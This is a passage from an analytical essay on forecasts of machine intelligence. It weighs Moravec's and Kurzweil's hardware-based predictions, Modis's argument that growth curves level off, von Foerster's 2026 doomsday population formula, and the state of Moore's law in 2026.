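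Hanson also objected that Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware (chess, vision, speech and handwriting) were weak evidence about other areas of research. Many researchers had avoided those four areas because they thought computing power was the limit there, and had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew. Hanson asked whether, if hardware sets the pace, the field should dismiss most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

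Moravec worked through that suggestion with a simple model. He supposed that 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations would reach human-level AI in year 20, when a workstation had become powerful enough. If there were only ten researchers and the others' money went to supercomputers, the ten would have the necessary power by year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, since many discoveries depend on luck, which improves with more attempts. He still called computing power "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time. In his model, hardware sets only the earliest possible date, and progress also depends on how many experiments people can run. Hanson replied that a proper forecast would need to include an estimate of the number of experiments required, and Moravec had no such figure.

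Later progress has supported Moravec's view that hardware is important. From about 2012, developers who trained neural networks on much faster chips obtained abilities that decades of hand-written programs had not produced. They also needed better network designs and very large datasets, so McCarthy was right that existing ideas were not enough. No one has demonstrated his stronger claim, that a computer from the 1970s could have human-level intelligence.

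### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected commerce to supply the missing experiments. In *Rise of the Robots* he described a series of "universal robots", about as big as people, which owners could program for many jobs. Sales of each generation would pay to develop the next, and the series would roughly retrace the evolution of animal minds.

Moravec expected the first generation of robots by 2010, with 5,000 MIPS and the abilities of a lizard. These robots would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish, but their programs would have to cover every situation explicitly. The second generation would have 100,000 MIPS, comparable to a mouse, and would learn from experience. Software would reward a robot for finishing a job quickly and penalise it for breaking something, and the robot would gradually come to favour the methods that worked.

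Monkey-like robots with 5 million MIPS would rehearse their actions in a simulation of the world that included objects, customs and people's feelings. In Moravec's example, a robot asked why there were candles on the table could consult its model of the house, its owner and itself, and answer that it had put them there because its owner liked candlelit dinners. The fourth generation, with the full 100 million MIPS, would add programs for abstract reasoning. Moravec expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

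Moravec deliberately put reasoning last because he thought the founders of AI had made a giant mistake in trying to capture conscious thought alone. Most human skill, he argued, is unconscious and rests on hundreds of millions of years of evolution. In his 1998 paper he pictured human abilities as a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks.

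### Machines as descendants

Moravec expected machines to surpass humans soon after equalling them, and his own scale shows why. A mouse's brain is about a thousandth the size of a human's, and computing power that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years. If that pace held for a decade after machines equalled humans, they would have as large an advantage in computing power over us as we have over mice. Their advantage in intelligence would be equally large only if intelligence rises with brain size.

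In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec was sure that fourth-generation robots would outperform people in every kind of work, intellectual or physical. Whole companies would operate without human employees or investors. People would still help to write the laws that governed those companies, but would otherwise live much as comfortable retirees do now. Robot scientists, which Moravec called "our artificial progeny", would have made most of the discoveries known to science in 2050.

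Moravec's use of family language for machines reflects his view that a machine that inherits human knowledge is a descendant, even though it inherits no human biology. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) described intelligent machines as the final step in a revolution in the nature of life. Genes and natural selection had produced creatures that pass on knowledge through culture, which changes much faster than genes. Once machines could carry the culture forward, evolution through DNA might stop altogether.

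In *Mind Children*, Moravec described a growing partnership between people and machines in which the boundary between the two would eventually disappear. He also proposed that people could leave their bodies by uploading. But he believed it would matter little in the long run whether humans were closely involved. His forecast doesn't depend on whether a person could survive such changes, a question that worried Vinge.

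The forecast needs an extra assumption, because greater computing power might explain how machines come to do all the work, but not why they would develop aims of their own or continue human culture once they no longer depended on people. A company without employees still operates under laws, and in *Rise of the Robots* people have a pivotal part in writing them. Moravec's retired humans and his independent machine lineage are different outcomes, and the same curve of computing power is consistent with both.

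### What $1,000 buys in 2026

The date Moravec forecast for cheap hardware is about now, but whether the forecast has come true depends heavily on which hardware and arithmetic one counts. In January 2025 the chip maker Nvidia launched a graphics card, the GeForce RTX 5080, at a list price of $999. Nvidia rates it at about 5.6 × 10^13 operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a little over half of Moravec's figure. For the much less precise four-bit arithmetic that some AI models can use, it advertises about 1.8 × 10^15, or eighteen times his figure. The general-purpose processor in a $1,000 personal computer reaches a few hundred thousand MIPS on common benchmarks, several hundred times less than his figure.

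These numbers differ so much because MIPS and modern chip ratings measure different things. Moravec counts instructions, which include fetching data and deciding what to do next, whereas chip makers count only additions and multiplications. A graphics chip also applies one instruction to many numbers at once, so its operations far outnumber its instructions. The rating depends on how many bits each number has, too, because a chip can do many four-bit multiplications in the time and space that one 32-bit multiplication takes. Nvidia's four-bit figure also assumes that half of the numbers are zero and that the chip can skip them.

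Chip makers also quote a peak speed that assumes every part of the chip is busy, while Moravec took his figures from benchmark programs that test memory as well as arithmetic. He had seen how large the difference could be in 1992, when he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from the machine, while the computer on his desk gave him 20.

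The graphics card is probably the fairest comparison for Moravec's purposes, because detecting edges means doing the same simple arithmetic on every part of an image, which graphics chips do well. By that standard, his forecast of 10^14 operations a second for about $1,000 before 2030 looks roughly right, especially as $1,000 in 1998 bought about as much as $2,000 does now. But growth was slower than he reported for the 1990s. Computing power doubled about seventeen times in the 26 years between a 500-MIPS laptop that he priced at $1,600 in 1999 and the card of 2025, or once every year and a half, even if an instruction and an arithmetic operation are counted as equal.

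The card does much worse on his memory requirement. It has 16 gigabytes of fast memory, about 6,000 times less than the 100 million megabytes he thought a brain needed. Disks can hold that much, but his ratio of one megabyte per MIPS requires reading it all in about a second, which no $1,000 machine could do.

Robots are further behind Moravec's schedule than chips are. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected enough computing power for reptile-like machines within ten years, but by 1999 he had moved their arrival to 2010. His more modest predictions did well. He foresaw small vacuum cleaners that learn their way around a home, and these are now ordinary products. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. But he expected the first universal robot to do almost any simple chore, and he thought customers would want it to work for six months without a serious fault. Companies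 are trying out human-shaped robots in factories, warehouses and a few homes, but none has publicly shown one doing general housework to that standard.

AI has also developed in a different order from the one he planned. AI systems now write, program and solve mathematical problems at a high level, although robots still struggle with chores that he assigned to the lizard stage. This fits his landscape, where hand-eye coordination lies on a peak, but not his belief that abstract reasoning would have to be built on animal-like perception and movement. Developers instead trained programs on enormous amounts of human writing.

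### From equal hardware to equal intelligence

Moravec's own writing contains a counterexample to the idea that equal computing power brings equal intelligence. In the 1970s he noted that elephants have brains about five times the size of ours and that sperm whales have the largest brains of all. The scaling rule he later adopted would give an elephant 500 million MIPS. He was willing to suppose that humans were not the most intelligent animals individually, and attributed human dominance to culture. McCarthy thought humans probably were the most intelligent. Either view weakens the inference from computing power to intelligence, because it implies that a brain's abilities depend heavily on how it is organised or on what it has learned from others.

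More recent work supports the size of Moravec's estimate better than his method. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of calculation. He found it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 floating-point operations a second would be enough, and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be. Moravec's 10^14 lies inside that range. But Carlsmith gave less weight to estimates that scale up from the retina, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain and partly because some recent models of retinal cells need far more computation than Moravec allowed.

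Carlsmith used "enough" narrowly, assuming that the computer also had sufficient memory, that data could move through it fast enough, and that someone had written or trained the right software, which he thought might be very hard. Training a program usually takes far more computation than running it. In one of his examples, an image-recognition network needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A machine that could run a human-level program might therefore be far too weak to create one.

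Moravec saw part of this problem. He expected manufacturers to train robot software on central computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots, then copy the results into every machine they sold. Companies now develop AI systems in much the same way. This also means the date when a $1,000 computer matches a brain matters less than he supposed, because the first human-level system could run in a data centre at a much higher price. He had dismissed that possibility because he thought nobody would pay for it.

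Moravec also thought the software was within reach because evolution had produced human intelligence through at most about 10^18 trials, counting every animal that lived or failed to, and engineers had already repeated much of the work. The search is therefore finite, but at a billion trials per second it would still take about thirty years. Engineers can take shortcuts that evolution could not, such as copying what one machine has learned into another, but nobody knows how much of the search those shortcuts remove.

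Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that if his assumption was wrong, people would someday find skills that robots could not acquire even after they had enough computing power to match a whole brain. Nvidia now sells a computer for robots, the Jetson Thor, for about $3,500, and rates it at about 2 × 10^15 four-bit operations a second. On the most generous count, a robot can already carry more computing power than Moravec thought a human brain has, but it still can't reliably tidy a kitchen. He could reply that its memory is too small, that four-bit operations do less than the instructions he counted, or that nobody has finished training it. These replies are reasonable, but with any of them he would be accepting that matching the brain's speed does not by itself produce its abilities, and he set no date by which those abilities should follow.

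## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Moravec's forecast depended on the price of computing continuing to fall for decades. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had built machines that read print and recognise speech, offered a general reason to expect that it would. Moravec expected machines to succeed humans, but Kurzweil expects humans to merge with their machines and considers the result human.

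### Why one S-curve would follow another

Kurzweil's argument grants sceptics of exponential growth a good deal. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, accepted that any particular method of doing something, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and eventually runs out of room. His law concerns the whole series of methods:

1. People use the products of each stage of a technology to create the next stage. Engineers design new computers with the help of existing ones, for example.
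2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money and effort into improving it.
3. When one method approaches its limit, inventors replace it with a different one, which starts a new S-curve.
4. The steep part of the new curve takes over as the old one flattens, so the envelope, a line along the top of the whole series, keeps rising exponentially.

The fourth step assumes more than the third. Suppose each method improves performance a thousandfold before it stops. If every method takes 20 years, the envelope is exponential. If each takes twice as long as the one before, the same gains arrive after 20, 60, 140 and 300 years, and growth is slower than exponential even though the succession never ends. Kurzweil therefore needs new methods to arrive soon enough to keep growth exponential. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) attributes this timing to "research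 pressure". When engineers in the 1950s could no longer make vacuum tubes smaller and cheaper, they had a strong reason to develop something else. Such pressure explains why people look for a successor, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

Kurzweil thinks the same process operates in nature. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) describes technology as a continuation of biological evolution, because evolution created the humans who created technology. He also plotted milestones from early life to the computer, though critics dispute his choice of events.

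Growth in nature usually stops when resources run out. Kurzweil's example is rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they lack food and space. He argues that technology draws mainly on the tools it has already produced and on human ingenuity in changing markets, and he considers these resources relatively unbounded. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation. In 2001 he thought civilisation would not approach that limit in the 21st century, but by 2010 he expected civilisation to reach it late in the century.

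He also narrowed the law, from "all of technology" in 2001 to information technologies in 2010. Some people had asked where the eight-blade razors were, since razors had gone from one blade to two to four, and he answered that shavers are "not (yet) an information technology". The restriction also excludes awkward cases such as airliners, which fly no faster now than in the 1960s even though jets replaced propellers much as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Kurzweil had a good reason for it, because storing or sending a bit takes almost no material or energy, whereas carrying a passenger takes a lot. But he also declared that medicine had just become an information technology, because researchers could now read the genome. If a field can qualify that easily, the restriction excludes much less than it seems to.

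### The computing chart

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The horizontal axis shows the year, and the vertical axis shows, on a logarithmic scale, how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. Kurzweil (2002), in *The future of accelerating intelligence*, names five paradigms that the machines belong to.

| Paradigm | Kurzweil's example |
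|---|---|
| Electromechanical calculators | The machines that processed the 1890 US census |
| Relays | Codebreaking machines of the Second World War |
| Vacuum tubes | The computer that predicted Eisenhower's election for CBS in 1952 |
| Transistors | Computers in the first space launches |
| Integrated circuits | Personal computers |

The line bends upwards even on this scale, because the doubling time shrank. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil called this double exponential growth and wrote equations to account for it. Kurzweil (2007) added that a different set of machines, which Moravec compiled, shows the same progression.

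This is good evidence that the improvement began long before Moore's law and survived four changes of method. But four is a small number, all the changes were within one technology, and past replacements can't show that another is available. Kurzweil also accepted that matching the brain's hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for matching its abilities.

Events since 2001 allow a partial test of the law. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. In 2007 he said a nanotube circuit would reach the market the following year. Manufacturers now build memory chips in many layers, but nanotubes have not displaced silicon. Computing power per dollar kept rising without the clean replacement he had predicted.

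Computing power per dollar rose more slowly than Kurzweil expected. He estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. Nvidia's $999 card of 2025 is about 11 times too slow on its four-bit rating and about 360 times too slow on its 32-bit rating, though adjusting for inflation would nearly halve both figures. His forecast for supercomputers was more accurate. He expected one to reach the same speed by 2010, and China's Tianhe-2 passed it in 2013.

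Kurzweil argued that even large errors in the brain estimate would shift his dates by relatively few years, because exponential growth soon makes up the difference. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every year and a half, $1,000 (ignoring inflation) will buy the performance he estimated in about 2030 on the four-bit count and 2038 on the 32-bit count. Although a delay of seven to fifteen years is minor in the history of technology, it matters a great deal to someone who expects human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045.

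### Merger as transcendence

In *The Singularity Is Near: When Humans Transcend Biology*, Kurzweil (2005) applied the law to human beings. The book divides history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology and DNA, brains, technology, the merger of human technology with human intelligence, and a last one in which "the universe wakes up". In this scheme, the biological brain is another method with a limit, and the next method is a hybrid of biological and nonbiological thinking.

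Kurzweil expected much of this to depend on nanobots, robots the size of blood cells or smaller. They would first scan the brain from inside its capillaries, in enough detail for engineers to copy its design. Later they would connect living brains to computers. He uses "Singularity" for a period in which technology changes too fast for unenhanced people to follow, although the growth rate stays finite. Unlike Vinge in his stronger statements, Kurzweil thinks people can already say meaningful things about life after the Singularity, and that they will understand more as they become more intelligent.

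Kurzweil gives two reasons for calling the result human. In 2001 he argued that nonbiological intelligence would derive from biological designs, so "our civilization will remain human". He also holds that humans characteristically extend themselves, saying in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans." On that definition almost anything people turn themselves into would be human, so the claim is hard to refute but leaves open how much of present human life would survive. Fortune printed his remark next to a warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider that the person who remains after too many changes may not be the one who chose them.

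Moravec and Kurzweil agree that nonbiological minds will eventually do most of the thinking. They differ over what happens to people alive at the time. Moravec expects them to retire, whereas Kurzweil expects them to add machine capacity to their own minds and so become the successors.

Kurzweil's forecast differs less from Moravec's than it first seems. Kurzweil expected superhuman intelligences to act as "transcendent servants" to people who refused enhancement, using a trivial part of their power. This is close to the comfortable retirement Moravec imagined for humans. People who accepted enhancement would themselves be mostly machine. If someone's intelligence grew a millionfold while the biological part stayed the same, that part would contribute a millionth of the total.

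Kurzweil's order of events is a bigger problem for the merger. He expects human-level AI by 2029 but places the merger in the 2030s. He also wrote in 2001 that a computer that reaches the human level "will necessarily soar past it", partly because machines can instantly share what they learn. Machines would therefore be ahead of people for some years before the merger. His law gives no reason why they would wait for people, or why people would still be able to decide the terms of a merger.

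### What 2029 and 2045 refer to

Kurzweil has kept the date 2029 for more than 25 years but has described the event in several ways. In his exchange with More, he predicted that researchers would by then have reverse-engineered the brain well enough to recreate its mental powers. In the 2005 book, he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing so well that people could not tell it from a human. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay published by the University of Southern California, quotes a much stronger version, in which an AI can "do everything that any human being can do".

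These events could happen decades apart. A program might pass for a person in conversation without being able to cook a meal, and engineers might build such a program without understanding the brain. Kurzweil made the most precise version of the prediction in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Their rules require three judges and two-hour interviews, a far harder test than the short conversations in which chatbots can already pass for people.

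Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045. In his 2005 book, he estimated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second, about as many as all human brains together perform. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing, a single year's new machines would have a billion times that capacity, and he chose this multiple as the mark of a profound transformation. He had to choose some multiple because an exponential has no threshold of its own. With one doubling a year, a multiple of a million would have given a date about ten years earlier.

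According to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report, Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* keeps both dates and the nanobots but now predicts that human intelligence will grow a millionfold by 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that people would multiply their "effective intelligence" a billionfold by the same year. These multiples may not measure the same thing, but the predicted increase changed by a factor of a thousand while the date stayed the same, which suggests that the date doesn't depend on a settled measure of intelligence.

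Kurzweil repeated the forecast at the HumanX conference in San Francisco in April 2026. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) reported in *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* that Kurzweil conceded the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was vague but was certain AGI would arrive by 2029. Kurzweil also said that in the early 2030s people would find it hard to tell whether a thought came from their brain or from AI, and that later in the decade AI would enter the brain without surgery.

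Kurzweil has pushed back at least one of his predicted dates. In 2016 he said that from about 2029 medical progress would add a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, but he now gives 2032. By his estimate, people currently get back four months for each year they live, so the rate would have to triple in six years.

### How accurate his forecasts have been

Unusually, Kurzweil has made many forecasts and given dates for them. *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published in 1999, contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he graded 147 of the predictions for 2009, calling 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning that they were only a few years away. The two groups make up 86 per cent of the total. Dan Luu's review of forecasters' records, *Futurist predictions*, notes that others often repeat this figure, including Peter Diamandis, who founded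 Singularity University with Kurzweil.

Independent graders reached very different results. Nine volunteers assessed the predictions for 2009, which the organiser had divided into 172 statements. They counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results from another 34 volunteers, who assessed 105 statements about 2019. Both groups used a five-step scale from true to false. The table leaves out the middle grades.

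| Predictions for | Graded by | Fully right | Nearly right | Plainly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 78% | 8% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 27% | 15% | 32% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 12% | 12% | 52% |

Much of the gap for 2009 comes from vague wording. Kurzweil had written that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore music players as pins. He also marked as correct a prediction about displays that project images onto the eye, because a few such products existed. He had predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and he counted cameras and music players as portable computers. Each reading is possible, but someone who used the book to plan for 2009 would probably have expected something else.

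The volunteers could mark such statements as weakly true or weakly false, or decline to decide, but their percentages still depend on how the organiser divided the text. *Assessing Kurzweil: the results*, a discussion of the 2009 grading, gives the example of a prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Counted as two predictions, this gives one failure and one very easy success. The discussion also suggests that volunteers may have been less charitable than the author, or unaware of recent products. In response to a more lenient early grading, a reader who accepted a prediction only if every part was right put Kurzweil's success rate at 10 to 20 per cent.

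Some of Kurzweil's predictions are too vague to grade. Marcott recalls in *Prediction* that Kurzweil told a TED audience in 2005 that computers would "disappear" by 2010 because they would be so small. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* uses this prediction as an example of the problem. Computers have not disappeared, but billions of tiny ones sit unnoticed inside other objects.

Self-grading may explain part of his high score. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist reports marking his own forecasts from the 1990s and finding 88 per cent of them correct or essentially correct, almost the same as Kurzweil's figure for himself. The volunteers' lower figures are more trustworthy, but they don't show that Kurzweil is a poor forecaster. Getting about two-fifths of specific ten-year predictions right may be impressive, but nobody had other people's forecasts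 of the same events for comparison. His results for 2019 are clearly worse, and the prediction that the volunteers rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

The kinds of predictions Kurzweil got wrong matter more to his argument than his overall accuracy. One contributor to the discussion thought he had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change and had done better on software. His 2001 essay fits that judgement, since he predicted that computers would learn to read in the 2010s and could then work through all the world's literature. This is close to how developers came to train language models, although he found copying the brain a more compelling route. His failed predictions for 2019 include fully convincing artificial touch and images so lifelike that callers seem to be in the room. The merger needs a device that works inside the body, so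 it more closely resembles his failed predictions than his successful ones.

Kurzweil now also has a commercial interest in the merger. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported in September that he had become an adviser to Subsense, which is developing a brain interface that needs no surgery. Users would inhale nanoparticles, and a headset with magnetic coils would use them to stimulate neurons or read their activity. "Ultimately, we want to merge the smartphone with the brain," he said at the company's event, according to International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*. The headset displayed there was a non-working mock-up. According to the same article, Neuralink, the best-funded company in the field, had put surgical implants into roughly a dozen people. The implants let paralysed patients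 control a computer by thought but did not make anyone more intelligent.

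## The case that growth curves level off

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but expects the whole series to keep growing exponentially for most of this century. Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, thinks the series levels off too. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, he argued that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential and that every exponential is the early part of a logistic curve.

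### Why early growth doesn't reveal the ceiling

Modis's argument starts from the fact that growth uses something up. Rabbits need grass, and a new product needs people who don't yet own one. As an equation, the logistic rule is:

dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

Here X is the size, M is the ceiling and a is the early growth rate. While X is a tiny fraction of M, the bracketed term is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential.

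The table compares an exponential that doubles every period with two logistic curves that have the same early growth rate but ceilings of 1,000 and 100,000.

| Period | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 113 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 | 7,572 |
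| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 91,294 |

By period 5 the quantity has grown about thirtyfold, but the three curves are still within about 3 per cent of one another. Someone whose measurements are off by 5 per cent couldn't tell which curve the data follow, even though one ceiling is a hundred times higher than the other and the exponential has none. By period 10 the curve with the lower ceiling has clearly bent, but the one with the higher ceiling still looks exponential.

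A long record of exponential growth is weak evidence that the growth will continue, and equally weak evidence that it is about to stop. Modis calculated that when a logistic curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the corresponding exponential is 15 per cent above it, a gap he thinks most people would notice. The ceiling is then between seven and eight times the present level. If no bend is visible, the ceiling could be ten times the present level or a billion times.

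In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) nevertheless claims to know roughly where the ceiling is, and calls this his simplest and most fundamental argument. Kurzweil says that many technologies are now near the "knee" where growth starts to look explosive. Modis places any such knee at no more than about 13 per cent of the ceiling. He also thinks it can't be much below 10 per cent, because a process smaller than that can't seriously affect society. He compares it to a tree so small that a rabbit can still eat it. If he is right, technologies at the knee have only about tenfold growth left.

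The comparison with a seedling doesn't support that conclusion, because a technology's effect on society depends on what it can do now, not on how that compares with an unknown future maximum. Modis's own fits to world population show that early data are a poor guide to where growth will level off. His curve for the twentieth century levels off at about 9 billion people, but his curve for the past two thousand years levels off at 1.75 trillion, nearly 200 times as many.

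His forecasts have a mixed record. He fitted a logistic curve to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 and correctly predicted that they would level off at a little over 2 per cent of all deaths, when others feared a catastrophe. He also predicted that growth in US output would slow progressively from 2013, but growth rose from about 1.8 per cent a year in 2000–2012 to about 2.4 per cent in the following twelve years. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent of the population, but about three-quarters of the world's people are now online. He had allowed for another phase of growth after a lull of about ten years, which makes the forecast hard to refute because a forecaster can attribute any growth beyond a predicted ceiling to the next S-curve.

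### The chart of milestones

Modis had a personal reason to object to one of Kurzweil's main charts, because most of the data came from him. The chart plots events from the beginning of the universe to the computer, showing how long ago each one happened and how long it took for the next to follow. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line running towards the present, as though history had been accelerating all along.

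Kurzweil presented the chart as evidence from 15 independent sources, but by Modis's count only 12 were independent. One list, from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, had arrived without dates, so Modis added them. Another consisted of Modis's own guesses. The fifteenth was an average of 13 of the others, which Modis had published in a later article. Some of the independent lists were also weak. A biology professor had posted one online as a class assignment. Most covered only the period their authors studied, so the number of events in a period partly reflects how many specialists wrote about it.

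Modis also complained about the R² values that Kurzweil printed on his exponential charts. R² measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It can be perfect even when one line is nearly flat and the other nearly vertical, so a high value doesn't show that an exponential is the right curve.

A more basic problem is that people remember recent events better than distant ones, a possibility Modis himself raised as a devil's advocate. Suppose people remember three events from each tenfold stretch of the past, such as those of 1,000, 464, 215 and 100 years ago. The gap between each event and the next is then 54 per cent of the earlier event's age, and plotting these gaps on Kurzweil's axes gives a straight line. People in the year 1000 who remembered events in the same way would have drawn the same line pointing to the year 1000.

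Modis still used the data to make a forecast. He grouped 302 events into 28 milestones, assumed the milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If importance is constant, change rises whenever the gaps get shorter, so the rising curve shows only that the milestones get closer together. His exponential fit predicted milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, then one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within another year. His logistic fit predicted the next milestone in 2033 and the one after it in 2078.

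Modis wrote in a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, that none of the milestones expected by then on the exponential trend had appeared, and he took this as support for the logistic. The infinite change didn't happen either. But Modis decides what counts as a milestone, and someone else might include the neural networks of the 2010s. His test also has little bearing on Kurzweil's forecasts for computing, which don't rely on gaps between historical events shrinking to zero.

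### The population formula that reached infinity in 2026

World population is a better test, because the data are good and the predicted date has now passed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a cybernetics researcher at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* entitled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They accepted that crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, as the logistic equation assumes. But people can communicate and work together, so they suggested that a larger population might become better at overcoming hazards and grow faster. They made the percentage growth rate rise with the number of people and fitted the result to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

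N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the population and t is the year. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until it becomes infinite. It therefore doubles each time the remaining years halve and reaches infinity on a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster didn't believe this would literally happen. The date was also his birthday, as Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out.

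The formula typically came within 7 per cent of the historical estimates, partly because its central idea, that larger populations go with better technology and faster growth, held for most of history. But the close fit didn't establish the date, even though the paper put the uncertainty at only five and a half years. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the formula, notes that setting the infinity around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also gives a reasonable fit.

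*Doomsday Friday* (Pielke, 2026) reports that the predictions were remarkably good for three decades. The table compares the formula with the United Nations' estimates.

| Date | Formula | World population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 billion |

The formula's prediction first exceeded the real population in about 1994. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the change to around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the real population was still higher than the prediction in 1994.

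The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. The formula predicted growth of 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 14 per cent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at 2.1 per cent between 1962 and 1965, according to The News International's *Growing world population to be 8 billion by 15th*, and then fell. Because growth in the 1960s was faster than predicted, the total population stayed ahead of the formula even after growth slowed. When the systems researcher Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987, the growth rate had been below its peak for about twenty years.

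Population growth slowed without people running out of food or space. Pielke attributes this to families choosing to have fewer children as incomes rose, schooling expanded and people moved to cities. The 1960 paper had proposed roughly halving the birth rate, and SciTechDaily reports that the birth rate is now slightly below half its 1960 level.

This outcome supports Modis's warning about extrapolation more than his logistic law. He too attributed the slowdown to rising living standards, but these don't set a fixed ceiling the way a field of grass does for rabbits. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects that the population will peak at 10.6 billion in 2092, above his ceiling of 9 billion, and then decline, whereas a logistic curve stays at its ceiling.

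### Moore's law in 2026

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, never thought his law would last indefinitely. In 1965 he observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he expected this to continue for at least ten years. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. Modis quotes him as saying that "no physical thing can continue to change exponentially forever" and reports that he expected the trend to end around 2015. Moore didn't expect a singularity either. He told IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that human abilities involve much more than intellect, and that he couldn't see how machines would close the whole gap.

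Moore predicted too early an end, and Modis also underestimated how many transistors a chip could hold. In 2012 Modis reasoned that chips had at most three generations of improvement left, which would increase their transistor count less than eightfold. The latest chip on his graph, Intel's Poulson, had 3.1 billion transistors, so his limit was about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion on a single piece of silicon. That is a thirtyfold increase in eleven years, or a doubling about every two and a quarter years, although the M3 Max includes a large graphics processor and Poulson didn't.

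Transistors are now shrinking much more slowly. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, started volume production of its "2-nanometre" process in late 2025. The name no longer refers to the size of anything on the chip. TSMC advertises that the process fits about 15 per cent more transistors into a typical chip of the same area than its 3-nanometre process. Moore's rate would require twice as many every two years. Manufacturers keep transistor counts per product rising partly by joining chips together. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. Its successor, Blackwell, has 208 billion on two pieces, so each piece holds only 30 per cent more than the H100.

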